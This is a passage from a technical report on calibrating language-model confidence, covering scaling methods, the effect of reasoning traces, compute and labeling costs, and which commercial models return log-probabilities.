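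The design also makes a high correlation almost automatic on the multiple-choice questions. If seven of ten responses judge an option correct and three judge it incorrect, the seven get a confidence of 0.7 and the three get 0.3. Exactly one of the two groups is right, so accuracy at 0.3 is always 100% minus accuracy at 0.7. If the majority is right 60% of the time, whether the vote is 6 to 4 or unanimous, the size of the majority doesn't help predict whether it is right. Accuracy is still 40% at confidences below 0.5, 50% at 0.5 and 60% above it, which gives a correlation of 0.90.

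The calibration plots are better evidence than the correlations, and Müller and colleagues report that the plots show close agreement between confidence and accuracy. Answer consistency was probably the best of the four scores, but it assigns high confidence to any mistake the model makes every time. Its advantage over the other three might also shrink if each had its own fitted correction.

### Certainty after a reasoning trace

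Sampling complete responses captures some uncertainty that the last token can't show. Let $r$ be a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer $a$. The probability of the answer is an average over all possible traces:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$$

The logits of the final token give only $P(a \mid r, x)$ for the trace the model wrote. Suppose 70% of traces conclude that the answer is C and 30% that it is B, and the model then writes the matching letter with probability 0.999. The overall probability of C is about 0.7, but any single response shows 0.999 for the letter it contains, because the uncertainty is in which trace the model writes. Rescaling the final token's logits can't recover that uncertainty, whereas ten sampled responses would split roughly 7 to 3 between C and B.

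This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment, where replacing the reasoning with reasoning that led to another decision nearly always changed the final token. Results from Müller and colleagues allow a further test. They asked base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models to answer questions from four multiple-choice datasets with a single letter, and recorded the letters' probabilities. If reasoning were what pushes the final token's probability towards 1, models that don't reason should be unaffected, and those with long reasoning traces should be affected most.

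Neither prediction held. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter without writing any reasoning. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were nearly always certain, while Qwen3 and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were less often certain even though they wrote more. On GPQA in the main experiment, responses averaged 6,827 tokens for Qwen3's reasoning model, between 4,300 and 5,251 for the two DeepSeek models, and 1,754 and 2,838 for the two versions of gpt-oss.

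Müller and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early, while the other models keep weighing several. This is compatible with the formula if the weighing sometimes ends without a firm conclusion, since the last token then still has something to decide. It remains an observation about a few model families, and two details of the method make it less certain:

- Magistral's reasoning almost never finished within the limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers cut it off and added a sentence telling the model to give the letter it considered most correct. Its certainty therefore comes from interrupted reasoning.
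- For the other models, the software allowed only A, B, C or D as the next token. Without this restriction, the four letters had held about 70% of the probability on average for reasoning models, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned ones. If a model was about to write something else, the relative probabilities of the letters may not reflect a decision at all.

The second point might help explain the conflict with the finding by Yaldiz and colleagues that smaller Qwen3 models were nearly always certain after reasoning. The difference in model size or prompt could also explain it.

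Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't help once the probabilities have collapsed, but they didn't test this. The claim is too strong for average confidence. If the top letter always leads the other three by 20 logits and is right 70% of the time, a temperature of 10.3 gives a calibrated confidence of 70%. Temperature scaling still can't separate right answers from wrong ones here, because every margin is the same. Real margins vary, and the log-probability of the second-best letter can show by how much. Whether that variation is informative depends on the task, as Damani and colleagues' contrasting results on HotpotQA and mathematics showed.

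### Finding the cause with new labels

Grading a few hundred answers from the new setting is usually enough to tell these failures apart. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is just under 3 points, so a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy is easy to detect. The AUROC of the original score, computed with the same labels, shows whether the score separates correct from incorrect answers, which a better calibration function would need.

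If AUROC is high but the corrected confidences are nearly constant or far from accuracy even on matched data, the problem is the fitted function. The collapsed Platt fits for code are the clearest example, and changing their input to log-odds requires no extra resources. Using a single curve for several tasks is also a problem with the fitted function, as long as the user knows which task each question comes from.

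If AUROC is close to 0.5, the score barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and any function fitted to it will predict roughly the base rate for every answer. Another score from the same log-probabilities may do better, as the probability of the least likely token did for detecting bugs. If the model was uncertain about which wording or reasoning trace to use, the user needs more samples or a model trained to state its confidence.

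If the correction works on held-out data from the old setting but fails on the new one, the relation between score and accuracy has changed. Fine-tuned models, separate classifiers and fitted temperatures all failed this way because each was fitted to answers to other questions. Some corrections do transfer, such as Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5, which worked on three evaluations, but confirming this for a new task requires labels from that task. The repair that takes the fewest resources is to refit one or two parameters on those labels.

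## What each approach costs and how the cost grows

Refitting a temperature takes milliseconds, but first the model has to produce answers and someone has to grade them. A fair comparison with fine-tuning has to include five costs: the labels, the model runs that produce answers and scores, the fitting or training, whatever the method adds to each later query, and the upkeep when the model or the task changes.

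| Approach | Labels | Model runs | Fitting or training | Added cost per query | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-only scaling | A few hundred to 1,000 per task | One per question | Under a second | Almost none | Refit for each model and task |
| Hidden-state methods | None for BaseCal-Proj; up to 2,000 questions per task for LitCab | One or more per question | Minutes, for a small added network | Under 10% | Retrain when the model changes |
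| LoRA | Usually thousands, plus a few hundred for scaling | One per question | Minutes to hours | None, or a few tokens for a stated confidence | Retrain, retest, store and serve |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 to over 100,000 questions with checkable answers | Many per question (32 for RLCR) | Hours to days | Extra text if the model states or explains its confidence | Retrain, retest, store and serve |
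| Repeated sampling | None, or a few hundred to correct the agreement rate | None in advance | None | About ten times the original cost | Recheck after changes |

### Operations in a worked example

This example uses illustrative arithmetic, not measurements, for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,000 labelled questions of 500 tokens each, including the answer. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards through the model, which takes two more operations per parameter to find how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and another two to find how it depends on the weights. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so it skips nearly all of the last two operations.

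| Step | Operations per parameter and token | Total operations | Time at 10¹⁴ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the logits | 2 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 70 seconds |
| Fitting T | – | About 4 × 10⁶ | Negligible |
| One LoRA pass | 4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 minutes |
| One full fine-tuning pass | 6 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 hours |

The figure for fitting T assumes four options per question, about ten operations per option and 100 trial temperatures. The last row assumes 10,000 prompts, each with eight answers of 1,000 tokens. The model writes each answer once, then trains all its weights on it once. The assumed speed is about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU. The example ignores attention (the work of comparing tokens with one another), which adds only about 1% at 500 tokens.

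Reinforcement learning takes 640 times as many operations as producing the logits, because it processes 160 times as much text and uses four times as many operations per token. Many training setups also run a frozen copy of the original model on every answer, to penalise the trained model for moving too far from it. This would raise the total to 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The LoRA figure is for one pass through the training data. LoRA training on graded answers also requires the 7 × 10¹⁵ operations that produce them. Liu and colleagues trained the LoRA baseline they compared with LitCab for ten passes. In the example, ten passes would take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, twenty times as many as producing the logits.

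Scaling without labels can take as much computation as training, or more. DACA runs a base model as well as the target, so if the two are the same size, it needs as many operations as one LoRA pass. SupportCal with two additional base models runs four models in all and needs twice as many operations, not counting any candidates tried and rejected.

### Memory and the speed of writing

The hardware needed depends on memory as well as the number of operations. At two bytes per parameter, the model in the example needs 14 GB of memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Together with the weight, its gradient and a more precise copy of the weight, these typically take 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for full fine-tuning. A LoRA setup with 3.4 million trained parameters adds only about 54 MB to the 14 GB. Both methods also need memory for intermediate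 results. Liu and colleagues could therefore fine-tune Llama2-7B with LoRA on their 48 GB GPU, but would have had trouble training all its weights.

Writing text is also much slower than reading it. A model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it has to write them one at a time. For each token it writes, the GPU reads all 14 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 9 milliseconds on an A100. Writing a single response therefore uses about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second, less than 2% of the assumed speed. Writing many responses at once lets them share each read of the weights, but this rarely recovers all the lost speed. If the writing in the reinforcement learning example ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the total would rise from 12 hours to about 40, even though writing accounts for only a quarter of the operations.

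### Reported running times

Li and colleagues timed ConfTuner and two earlier fine-tuning methods on four A40 GPUs:

| Method | Questions | Responses per question | Training time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | 2,000 | 1 | 4 minutes | 16 |
| LACIE | 10,000 | 10 | 26 minutes | 104 |
| SaySelf | 90,000 | 100 | 120 minutes | 480 |

The ConfTuner figure roughly matches the worked example. One pass over 2,000 questions of 500 tokens each should take an 8-billion-parameter model 5 to 8 GPU-minutes, depending on whether it trains with LoRA or in full. The A40 is slower than the assumed GPU, and the actual training may have used more passes or different lengths.

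Li and colleagues reused SaySelf's published dataset, so the reported training time of eight GPU-hours almost certainly understates the compute the full method needs. The dataset required 9 million responses. Even at the assumed speed and only 100 tokens per response, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 40 GPU-hours to generate them. Anyone applying SaySelf to a new model would have to generate new responses, because the data record how consistently that model answers.

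The same applies to reinforcement learning, on a larger scale. Damani and colleagues trained RLCR on 20,000 questions with 32 responses each, or 640,000 responses, eight times as many as in the worked example. If the responses were equally long, a single pass would take 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 100 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. C3RL's reward also requires ten attempts by the untrained model at each of 106,000 problems, or more than a million responses before training starts.

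### Parameter counts

The number of trained parameters determines how much there is to store, but it is a poor guide to the cost of training.

| Method | Trained parameters | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 2 bytes |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 4 bytes |
| LoRA on an 8B model, common setting | 3.4 million | 7 MB |
| Thermometer on Llama-2-Chat 7B | 6.3 million | 13 MB |
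| BaseCal-Proj on Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 million | 34 MB |
| LitCab on Llama2-7B | 131 million | 262 MB |
| Full fine-tuning of a 7B model | 7 billion | 14 GB |

LitCab has almost 40 times as many trained parameters as the LoRA setup. But its layer sits on top of a frozen model, so training computes each answer's hidden states only once and doesn't backpropagate through the model. LitCab trained its layer for at most 50 passes over the data. With 2,000 questions and four answers of about two tokens each, all 50 passes should take fewer than 10¹⁵ operations, less than a tenth of one LoRA pass in the example.

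Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) used the same shortcut in *Thermometer*. They stored the language model's last-layer features and trained a small network on them. The network has three branches, each of which reduces 4,096 numbers to 512 and then to one.

BaseCal-Proj needs no labels, but it takes more computing than temperature scaling. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained the projection on up to 10,000 unlabelled questions per dataset, and both the post-trained model and its base have to process every answer. With the lengths and model size from the worked example, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 23 minutes at the assumed speed. That is 20 times as much computing as temperature scaling needs on 1,000 labelled questions, but BaseCal-Proj would still be cheaper if grading those 1,000 answers took a person more than an hour or two.

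### What labels cost and what they buy

With $n$ labels and a true accuracy of $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The table applies this formula to an accuracy of 80%. The third column uses the earlier example, where every margin is 3 and the correct temperature is 2.16. It gives the resulting temperatures if the measured accuracy is one standard error too high or too low. The last column assumes grading an answer takes one minute.

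| Labels | Standard error | Fitted temperature | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 1.56 to 3.06 | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.81 to 2.60 | 1.7 hours |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 1.98 to 2.37 | 6.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.04 to 2.29 | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 2.13 to 2.20 | 167 hours |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so the first few hundred labels reduce it far more than the next few thousand. Methods with more parameters need more labels. For example, with 1,000 labels, histogram binning with ten equally filled bins has only 100 labels per bin, so each bin's confidence has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

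In Shen and colleagues' results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, an ordinary temperature fitted on labels from a subject needed more than about 30 of them to beat Thermometer's estimate, which uses no labels from that subject. Thermometer's results improved sharply as labelled training tasks increased from five to ten, and more slowly after that.

Labels can easily cost more than the computing. At invented prices of $30 an hour for a grader and $2 an hour for a GPU, 1,000 labels cost $500, producing the logits costs 4 cents, and a LoRA pass costs 8 cents. The reinforcement learning run costs $25, or about $80 if the model generates text slowly. A doctor or mathematician would charge more than $30 an hour for labeling. Cheaper computing therefore saves almost nothing on scaling or small LoRA runs.

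Scaling and fine-tuning both need labels, so both incur labeling costs. Fine-tuning usually needs more labels, first for training and then for a separate post-hoc correction. Both methods also need some labels for testing.

Labels cost almost nothing when correct answers already exist, as they do for exam questions, or when a program can check the model's answers. The 640-fold difference in computing then matters, especially for large models. The reinforcement learning run would cost at least $2,500 for a model with 700 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

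A language model can also do the grading. Tan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct compare each answer with a reference. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with one, though a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of 5%. Someone must still have written the reference answers. The model's instructions contain many worked examples, so each verdict takes roughly 1,500 tokens. Judging 1,000 answers takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, six times as many as producing the logits. This would take a GPU about seven minutes, or less if the server processed the fixed part of the instructions once and reused the result.

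Long answers cost more to label because each one makes several claims. In the LitCab experiments, Liu and colleagues graded model-written biographies by first using a language model to split each one into claims and find the part of the text each claim came from. They then retrieved Wikipedia passages for every claim and had GPT-4 decide whether the passages supported it. The biographies averaged only 77 tokens, but each needed many model calls.

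Some training methods need particular kinds of answers, such as wrong ones, which take more samples to collect as the model gets more accurate. For short questions, LitCab trains on three wrong answers per question, which Liu and colleagues obtained by sampling from the model repeatedly. This takes six samples per question on average if the model is right half the time, and 30 if it is right nine times in ten.

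### Costs that return with every query

A temperature or a Platt curve adds a few operations to each query. Lin and colleagues point out in their study of code revision that such functions need only the original run of the model. Their tests exclude P(True) and repeated sampling, which need further runs, because the delay would not be comparable.

Shen and colleagues report that Thermometer makes a query about 0.5% slower. Most of this overhead is avoidable because the method uses one temperature for a whole task and doesn't have to recompute it for each question. Estimating that temperature from 16 unlabelled questions gave results as good as using 128.

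Tan and colleagues call the added computation of BaseCal-Proj nearly negligible but give no running times. The projection is small, but the method also needs the base model's output layer, which has about 525 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B because the vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens. Together they add about 7% to the computation for each answer token. For a five-token answer to a 500-token prompt, that is less than 0.1% of the total, so the description is fair for the short answers in their experiments. For a long answer, the overhead would approach 7%. BaseCal-ReEval roughly doubles the operations, although its second model only processes the existing answer, which is faster than generating it. That model also has to stay in memory.

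Repeated sampling takes little work to set up but a lot of compute to run. In timings by Li and colleagues, a method that averages stated confidences over several responses took ten minutes on one A40, compared with one minute for ConfTuner. The method prompted the model only three times per question, so the tenfold difference must come partly from longer replies, each of which lists several possible answers.

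With enough queries, repeated sampling uses more computing than training. A 500-token query to the model in the worked example takes 7 × 10¹² operations, so nine additional samples take 6.3 × 10¹³ if the model rereads the prompt each time. After about 220 queries, sampling has used more computing than one LoRA pass, and after about 71,000, more than the whole reinforcement learning run. A service that handles a million queries a month would reach 71,000 in just over two days. Sampling is still reasonable for rare, important questions, or for a model that the user can't train.

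A more informative confidence can also save money later. Li and colleagues used confidence to choose 100 to 400 of a small Llama model's answers for GPT-4o to revise. For the same number of revisions, using ConfTuner's confidence instead of the original model's stated confidence improved the final accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA. Platt scaling the stated confidence would not have changed which answers were chosen, because it keeps them in the same order. The comparison didn't include the log-probabilities, which might have ordered the answers better than the stated confidence at no extra cost.

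### Growth with models, tasks and updates

Suppose a company uses three models for 20 tasks, and each model changes four times a year. If every combination of model and task needs its own temperature, the company has 60 temperatures to maintain and 240 fits to run each year. The fits take seconds in total, and a small text file can hold the results. Fitting separate curves for groups of questions, as Lin and colleagues did, multiplies the number of fits by perhaps five, but the time and storage needed are still small.

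The labelling method may greatly affect the amount of work. If each fit uses 200 answers and a person has to judge every one, the company needs 48,000 judgements a year, or 800 hours at a minute each. If it can instead grade responses automatically against reference answers, it needs to write only 4,000 of them and can reuse them after every update. A company with many models therefore benefits from choosing calibration questions with short, checkable answers, as long as the questions resemble the real queries.

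Sharing a temperature between tasks saves more labels. With Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, Shen and colleagues fitted one temperature on 56 subjects and applied it to the remaining subject. Averaged over all subjects, this reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 for a temperature fitted on the subject's own labels, so about 70% of the improvement required no labels from the new subject. Thermometer reached 0.08, also without labels from the new subject. Its temperatures, estimated with the 7-billion-parameter model, also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so one small network can be used for all three sizes.

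Tan and colleagues are more critical of shared temperatures. When they moved a temperature between four open-ended question sets, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by an average of 0.09, from 0.06 to about 0.15. BaseCal-Proj did equally well on new and familiar datasets, but its average ECE on these four was about 0.20, so a transferred temperature still had the lower average error. BaseCal-Proj doesn't need the labels, though, and it needs retraining only when the model changes.

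The company needs 12 fine-tuning runs a year, one for each model version, if a single run can cover all the tasks. If every task needs its own run, it needs 240. The 60 current LoRA adapters take up about 400 MB of storage, and a server can load them alongside one shared copy of each original model. Sixty fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models take up 840 GB, and each needs its own 14 GB of GPU memory while in use.

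Even with 12 fine-tuning runs a year, the company has to check each new version's accuracy and confidences on all 20 tasks, because fine-tuning can damage a model's answers and its calibration may not transfer. These 240 checks a year need about as many labelled answers as fitting the 240 temperatures.

### One training run for many users

The calculation is different for a developer whose model has many customers. If 1,000 customers each grade 200 answers for their own correction, they spend about 3,300 hours, or $100,000 at the invented wage of $30 an hour. That would buy 50,000 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning example needs about 40 GPU-hours if it generates text slowly, or roughly 4,000 for a model 100 times as large. A single run that made most of the local corrections unnecessary would cost much less than the customers' combined work, even if the developer had to repeat it for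 several releases.

The additional cost may be smaller still, because many developers already train their models with rewards for correct answers. Adding RLCR's squared-error term to the reward takes almost no computation, but the model also has to write its confidence and perhaps an analysis of its doubts. If this lengthens a 1,000-token response by 200 tokens, it adds about 20% to the cost of the training run, and customers then pay for the extra text in every query.

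Shared training can't replace all the local labels, because its calibration may not transfer to a customer's questions. But it can improve discrimination for all customers, which refitting can't. It is therefore cheaper when many customers have similar tasks, when they can't obtain labels, or when they would otherwise pay for ten samples per query. A customer with one stable task and useful log-probabilities has less to gain, since collecting 200 labels and fitting a Platt curve costs about $100.

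## Which commercial models return log-probabilities, and what remains without them

A Platt curve is easy to fit only if the model's interface returns log-probabilities, and by November 2026 the most capable closed models mostly did not return them. A few smaller OpenAI models apparently still do when the user switches reasoning off. For other closed models, users have to estimate confidence from the model's text, from a second model's judgement, or from a new kind of interface that returns probabilities instead of text.

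### OpenAI's models with reasoning on and off

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom settings for sampling randomness, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the same parameters as unsupported.

Whether the rest of the GPT-6 generation returns log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters whenever the effort is not "none". This implies that a model that accepts "none" still returns log-probabilities at that setting, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright.

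| Model | Released | Reasoning can be switched off | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | No | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | Yes | Apparently, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No | Not supported |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Yes | Apparently, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No | Not supported |
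| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | November 2025 to March 2026 | Yes | Returned in users' tests, with some errors |

The last row comes from *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. One user found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely tokens at each step. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability, but requesting two or more of the most likely tokens caused a server error. Another user later got a request for 20 tokens to work on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. These failures look like bugs, since OpenAI has a separate error message for requests it doesn't allow.

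Platt scaling would have worked on all three models, because it needs only the chosen token's log-probability, whereas temperature scaling needs the log-probability of every option.

Switching reasoning off probably makes answers to hard questions worse. To avoid this, a user could let a reasoning model answer, then show the question and answer to GPT-6 Sol or Luna with reasoning off, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "True". This is P(True) from a second model, and Platt scaling can correct it like any other score. It is unclear how well this score would separate right answers from wrong ones, because the second model may not recognise the first one's mistakes.

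Losing access to a reasoning model's log-probabilities matters more for some tasks than for others. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the answer's token probability was informative on HotpotQA but of little use on maths.

OpenAI is also retiring older models that return log-probabilities. It plans to shut down GPT-4o, one of the two large models that Luo and colleagues corrected with DACA, on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol as replacements. Both replacements accept "none", so customers may be able to keep using a logit-only method, but they will have to refit it.

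### Google, Anthropic and open-weight models

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI models, in July 2025. As Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, explained, a developer could request the chosen token's log-probability and those of up to 20 alternatives at each step. The announcement includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies a lukewarm comment about a restaurant:

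| Option | Log-probability | Probability | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 0.979 | 0.869 |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.004 | 0.053 |

The last column, which isn't in the announcement, shows why the advice accompanying the example is risky. Dong suggests accepting a classification automatically if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, which assumes that the raw probability is calibrated. Even a temperature of 2, lower than the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues needed for their RLHF model, would put "Neutral" below that threshold. The right temperature for Gemini could be higher or lower, and finding it requires labelled examples.

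In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned log-probabilities through Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. An August 2026 reply said this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It didn't answer J_Kvt's question about whether the feature would come back.

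Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field in the response empty. It doesn't report an error, so a program written for OpenAI's models may keep running without any scores. Anyone who moves a calibrated system to Claude should have it check for the empty field.

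Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit at every step, and no vendor can withdraw that access from a downloaded copy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so Müller and colleagues could record option probabilities from them. A customer who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company sees only what that company's interface returns.

### Why a vendor might withhold logits

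One good reason for providers to be cautious about returning log-probabilities is that logits reveal something about the weights in a model's last layer, though not about the rest of the network. The last layer turns a hidden state of a few thousand numbers into a much larger set of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary freely, and the pattern they follow depends on that layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could use this pattern to learn the size of the hidden state and, for some models, to recover most of the information in the last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reached similar conclusions.

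OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make this harder after Carlini and colleagues told them about it. But the vendors' statements on the current models don't give this or any other reason for withholding log-probabilities. Google launched its log-probabilities feature on Vertex AI more than a year after both papers appeared, so it can't have thought the risk was reason enough to withhold them then.

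OpenAI's rule hints at a different explanation. Log-probabilities become unavailable together with the sampling settings, and on several models both depend on whether reasoning is on. If OpenAI only wanted to protect its weights, switching reasoning off should make no difference, because the model presumably uses the same last layer either way. But OpenAI may care more about protecting Astra, which never returns log-probabilities, than about protecting Luna. The documents are compatible with both explanations.

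Calibration needs much less than full logits. Platt scaling uses one number per answer, and a vendor could supply a rounded version of it while revealing far less about the model's last layer. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani and colleagues argue for broader access. Token logits would let customers adapt a closed model, they argue, by using a small amount of their own data to reweight its token probabilities while the weights stay with the vendor. Their argument has become more relevant as OpenAI closes the other route to adaptation, fine-tuning.

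### Fine-tuning a closed model

OpenAI last added a fine-tuning option in June 2025, when it made direct preference optimisation available for three GPT-4.1 models. A month earlier it had launched reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores from a grader. In principle, a customer could have used a grader that penalised the squared error of the model's stated confidence, as RLCR does.

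OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with any fine-tuned versions of them. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned for better confidence in December 2026 would therefore be usable for only a few weeks.

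Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, announced in February 2026 that current customers could continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on its Foundry platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Both models date from 2024, so customers who use them forgo two years of improvement in answer quality. For many tasks, a recent open-weight model would be a better starting point for fine-tuning, and it also provides full logits.

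### Probabilities from a decision model

OpenAI sells one interface that returns probabilities, the Decisions API, which it released in beta on 6 October 2026 and made generally available on 22 October. The developer supplies text or images with questions and their permitted answers, and GPT-6 Luna, the only model available, returns a judgement without writing text. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) lists Jev from TypeSafe, Decider from Perplexity and Clef from Cloudflare among similar products.

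There are three kinds of question:

- A predicate returns the probability that a statement is true, such as 0.92 that a photograph shows a damaged product.
- A choice selects one of the developer's options. For a customer who was charged twice for an order, the article gives an example in which the billing department gets a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93.
- A score places the input on an ordered scale by averaging the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

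The first two work directly with the methods described earlier. A user can grade a few hundred decisions, take the log-odds of the returned probability, and fit a Platt curve. OpenAI suggests adding a fallback option such as "other" to a choice. This also matters for calibration, because without it the probabilities are conditional on one of the listed answers being right. The score is less useful as a measure of confidence, since an even split between levels 1 and 5 gives 3, the same as certainty about level 3.

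The article describes a typical use: a program automatically handles decisions whose probability is above some threshold and sends the rest to a person. The threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated on the user's own task. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tested two corrections for a model of this kind.

The same interface could also judge another model's answers if the user submitted a question with Astra's answer and asked, as a predicate, whether the answer is correct. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so 1,000 judgements of 500 tokens each would cost 5 cents. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Generating nine extra answers with it to each of 1,000 questions, with 400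 tokens in each prompt and 100 in each answer, would cost about $16, and more with reasoning.

The low price helps only if Luna's judgements separate right answers from wrong ones. Luna is OpenAI's cheapest and fastest GPT-6 model, and it would have to find errors made by a stronger one. In a roughly similar case, the small Llama model that Li and colleagues trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had only a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

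### Correcting a stated confidence

If the interface returns only text, the number of calls needed depends on the method used to estimate confidence. The counts below include the call that produces the answer.

| Source of the confidence | Calls to the answering model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A stated number | 1 | Nothing |
| A choice between answering and passing | 1 | A penalty for errors in the prompt |
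| Agreement among ten answers | 10 | Some randomness in the sampling |
| Four yes-or-no questions about confidence | 5 | Consistent replies |
| Results on similar questions | 1 | A way to measure similarity |
| A second model's judgement | 1 | One call to the second model |

All of them need graded answers for the correction, and a few hundred will usually do.

The simplest correction replaces each stated number with the accuracy observed at that number. Since models use so few different values, this amounts to a short lookup table. Isotonic regression builds the table while making sure that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Here is an invented example with 400 graded answers:

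| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 168 | 84% | 84% |
| 95% | 120 | 84 | 70% | 71% |
| 90% | 50 | 37 | 74% | 71% |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 50% |

Answers at 90% confidence were right slightly more often than those at 95%, so isotonic regression merges the two groups. The ECE falls from 0.198 to zero on these 400 answers, as it always does on the data used for the fit. For new answers, the three corrected values have standard errors of about 3, 3 and 9 percentage points, so the lowest value needs more labels before anyone relies on it.

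The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.173, mostly by removing the average overconfidence. Giving every answer a confidence of 76%, the overall accuracy, would already lower the score to 0.182, which is more than three-quarters of the improvement. Only the rest comes from differences between the stated confidences.

The main difficulty is that many answers share the same stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on most of Dai and Wang's questions, and a lookup table would assign all of these answers a confidence of 79%. Under the scoring rule from the opening section, the user should abstain on all of them. Many of those answers may have been almost certain to be right, but no function of the stated confidence can distinguish them from the others.

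Platt scaling also works on stated confidence, but the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the user has to replace 100% with something like 99.5% before the fit. The choice of replacement affects the result, and because so many answers can have a stated confidence of 100%, a lookup table is often safer. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each group keeps the table from giving a confidence of exactly 100%. A group with 15 correct answers out of 15 then gets 16/17, or 94%.

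### Correcting the agreement between samples

Sampling several answers breaks many of the ties, and for reasoning models it also captures uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will follow. Vendors' restrictions make sampling less convenient but don't prevent it. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any sampling temperature below 1, and Astra doesn't accept custom values at all. Answers still vary at the default setting, but users can't adjust how much.

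The share of answers that agree with the majority is usually too high as a confidence, even if the model's uncertainty is exactly right. Suppose the model gives each of two answers half the time, and each is right half the time. Ten samples will rarely split 5 to 5. The average share of the more common answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{10}{5}\frac{1}{2^{10}} = 0.623$$

so the agreement is 12 points too high on average. With only three samples the average share is 0.75, which is 25 points too high. This bias comes from choosing the majority after seeing the votes. It is largest when the model is most undecided, and it nearly disappears when one answer dominates.

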